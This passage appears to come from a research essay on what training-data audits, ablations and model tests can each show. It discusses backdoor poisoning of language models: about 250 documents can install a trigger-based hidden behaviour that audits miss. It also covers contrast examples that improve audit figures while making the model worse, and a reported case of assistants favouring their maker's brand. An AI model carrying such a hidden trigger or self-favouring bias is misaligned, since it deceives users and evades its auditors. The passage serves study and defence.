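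Other effects come from documents that are visible to an audit but too rare to affect its overall figures. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents could install a hidden behaviour in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 would round to 0% in any audit, and a random sample of 10,000 would have a 1 in 400 chance of including any of them.

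This doesn't mean that 250 advertisements would make a model promote products. The hidden behaviour appeared only in response to a particular phrase, so no ordinary text counteracted it. A general inclination to promote products is counteracted by all the text that doesn't promote anything, and probably depends much more on the share of the text that is advertising. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text is enough to shape a model's alignment.

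A document's effect could also depend on the rest of the training text. Suppose some harmful examples do little by themselves, but teach a model a hidden behaviour when the training set also contains clean examples that contrast with them. Adding the clean examples would lower the prevalence of harmful ones, so the audit results would improve while the model got worse. In the forecasting formula, a would then vary with the other training documents instead of being fixed. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models can generalise to unsafe behaviour even from pretraining text that is entirely safe.

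### Which claims need which evidence

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| About 2% of the text the model read was heavily commercial | An audit of the training text as used, corrected for label errors |
| The model has read private details that it could reveal | An audit |
| The model knows little about a precise subject | An audit of every document that finds almost nothing, plus a test of the model if the stakes are high |
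| Filtering out commercial pages makes a model promote products less | A training ablation that includes the usual later training |
| The model's political stances come from its corpus | A training ablation |
| The assistant favours certain brands | Tests of the finished model |
| The assistant refuses harmful requests | Tests of the finished model, repeated after any further fine-tuning |
| The model has no hidden behaviours | No audit or ablation can establish this, and tests can miss a trigger that nobody tries |

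An ablation like the one described for commercial bias would support a claim about how a model behaves only if the researcher also gave every model the same later training and measured its recommendations before and after that training. Otherwise the measured effect could be the opposite of the real one, as it would have been for toxic text.

Tests of a finished model have the opposite weakness, because they show what it does but not why. Parikh found that Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. These companies train on much of the same public web, so the gap probably comes from later training. If so, filtering web pages would do little to close it. If a developer found that an assistant favoured one brand of soil-testing kit, an audit could show how often that brand's pages occur in the corpus,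 but the developer would still have to train a model without those pages to find out whether they caused the preference.
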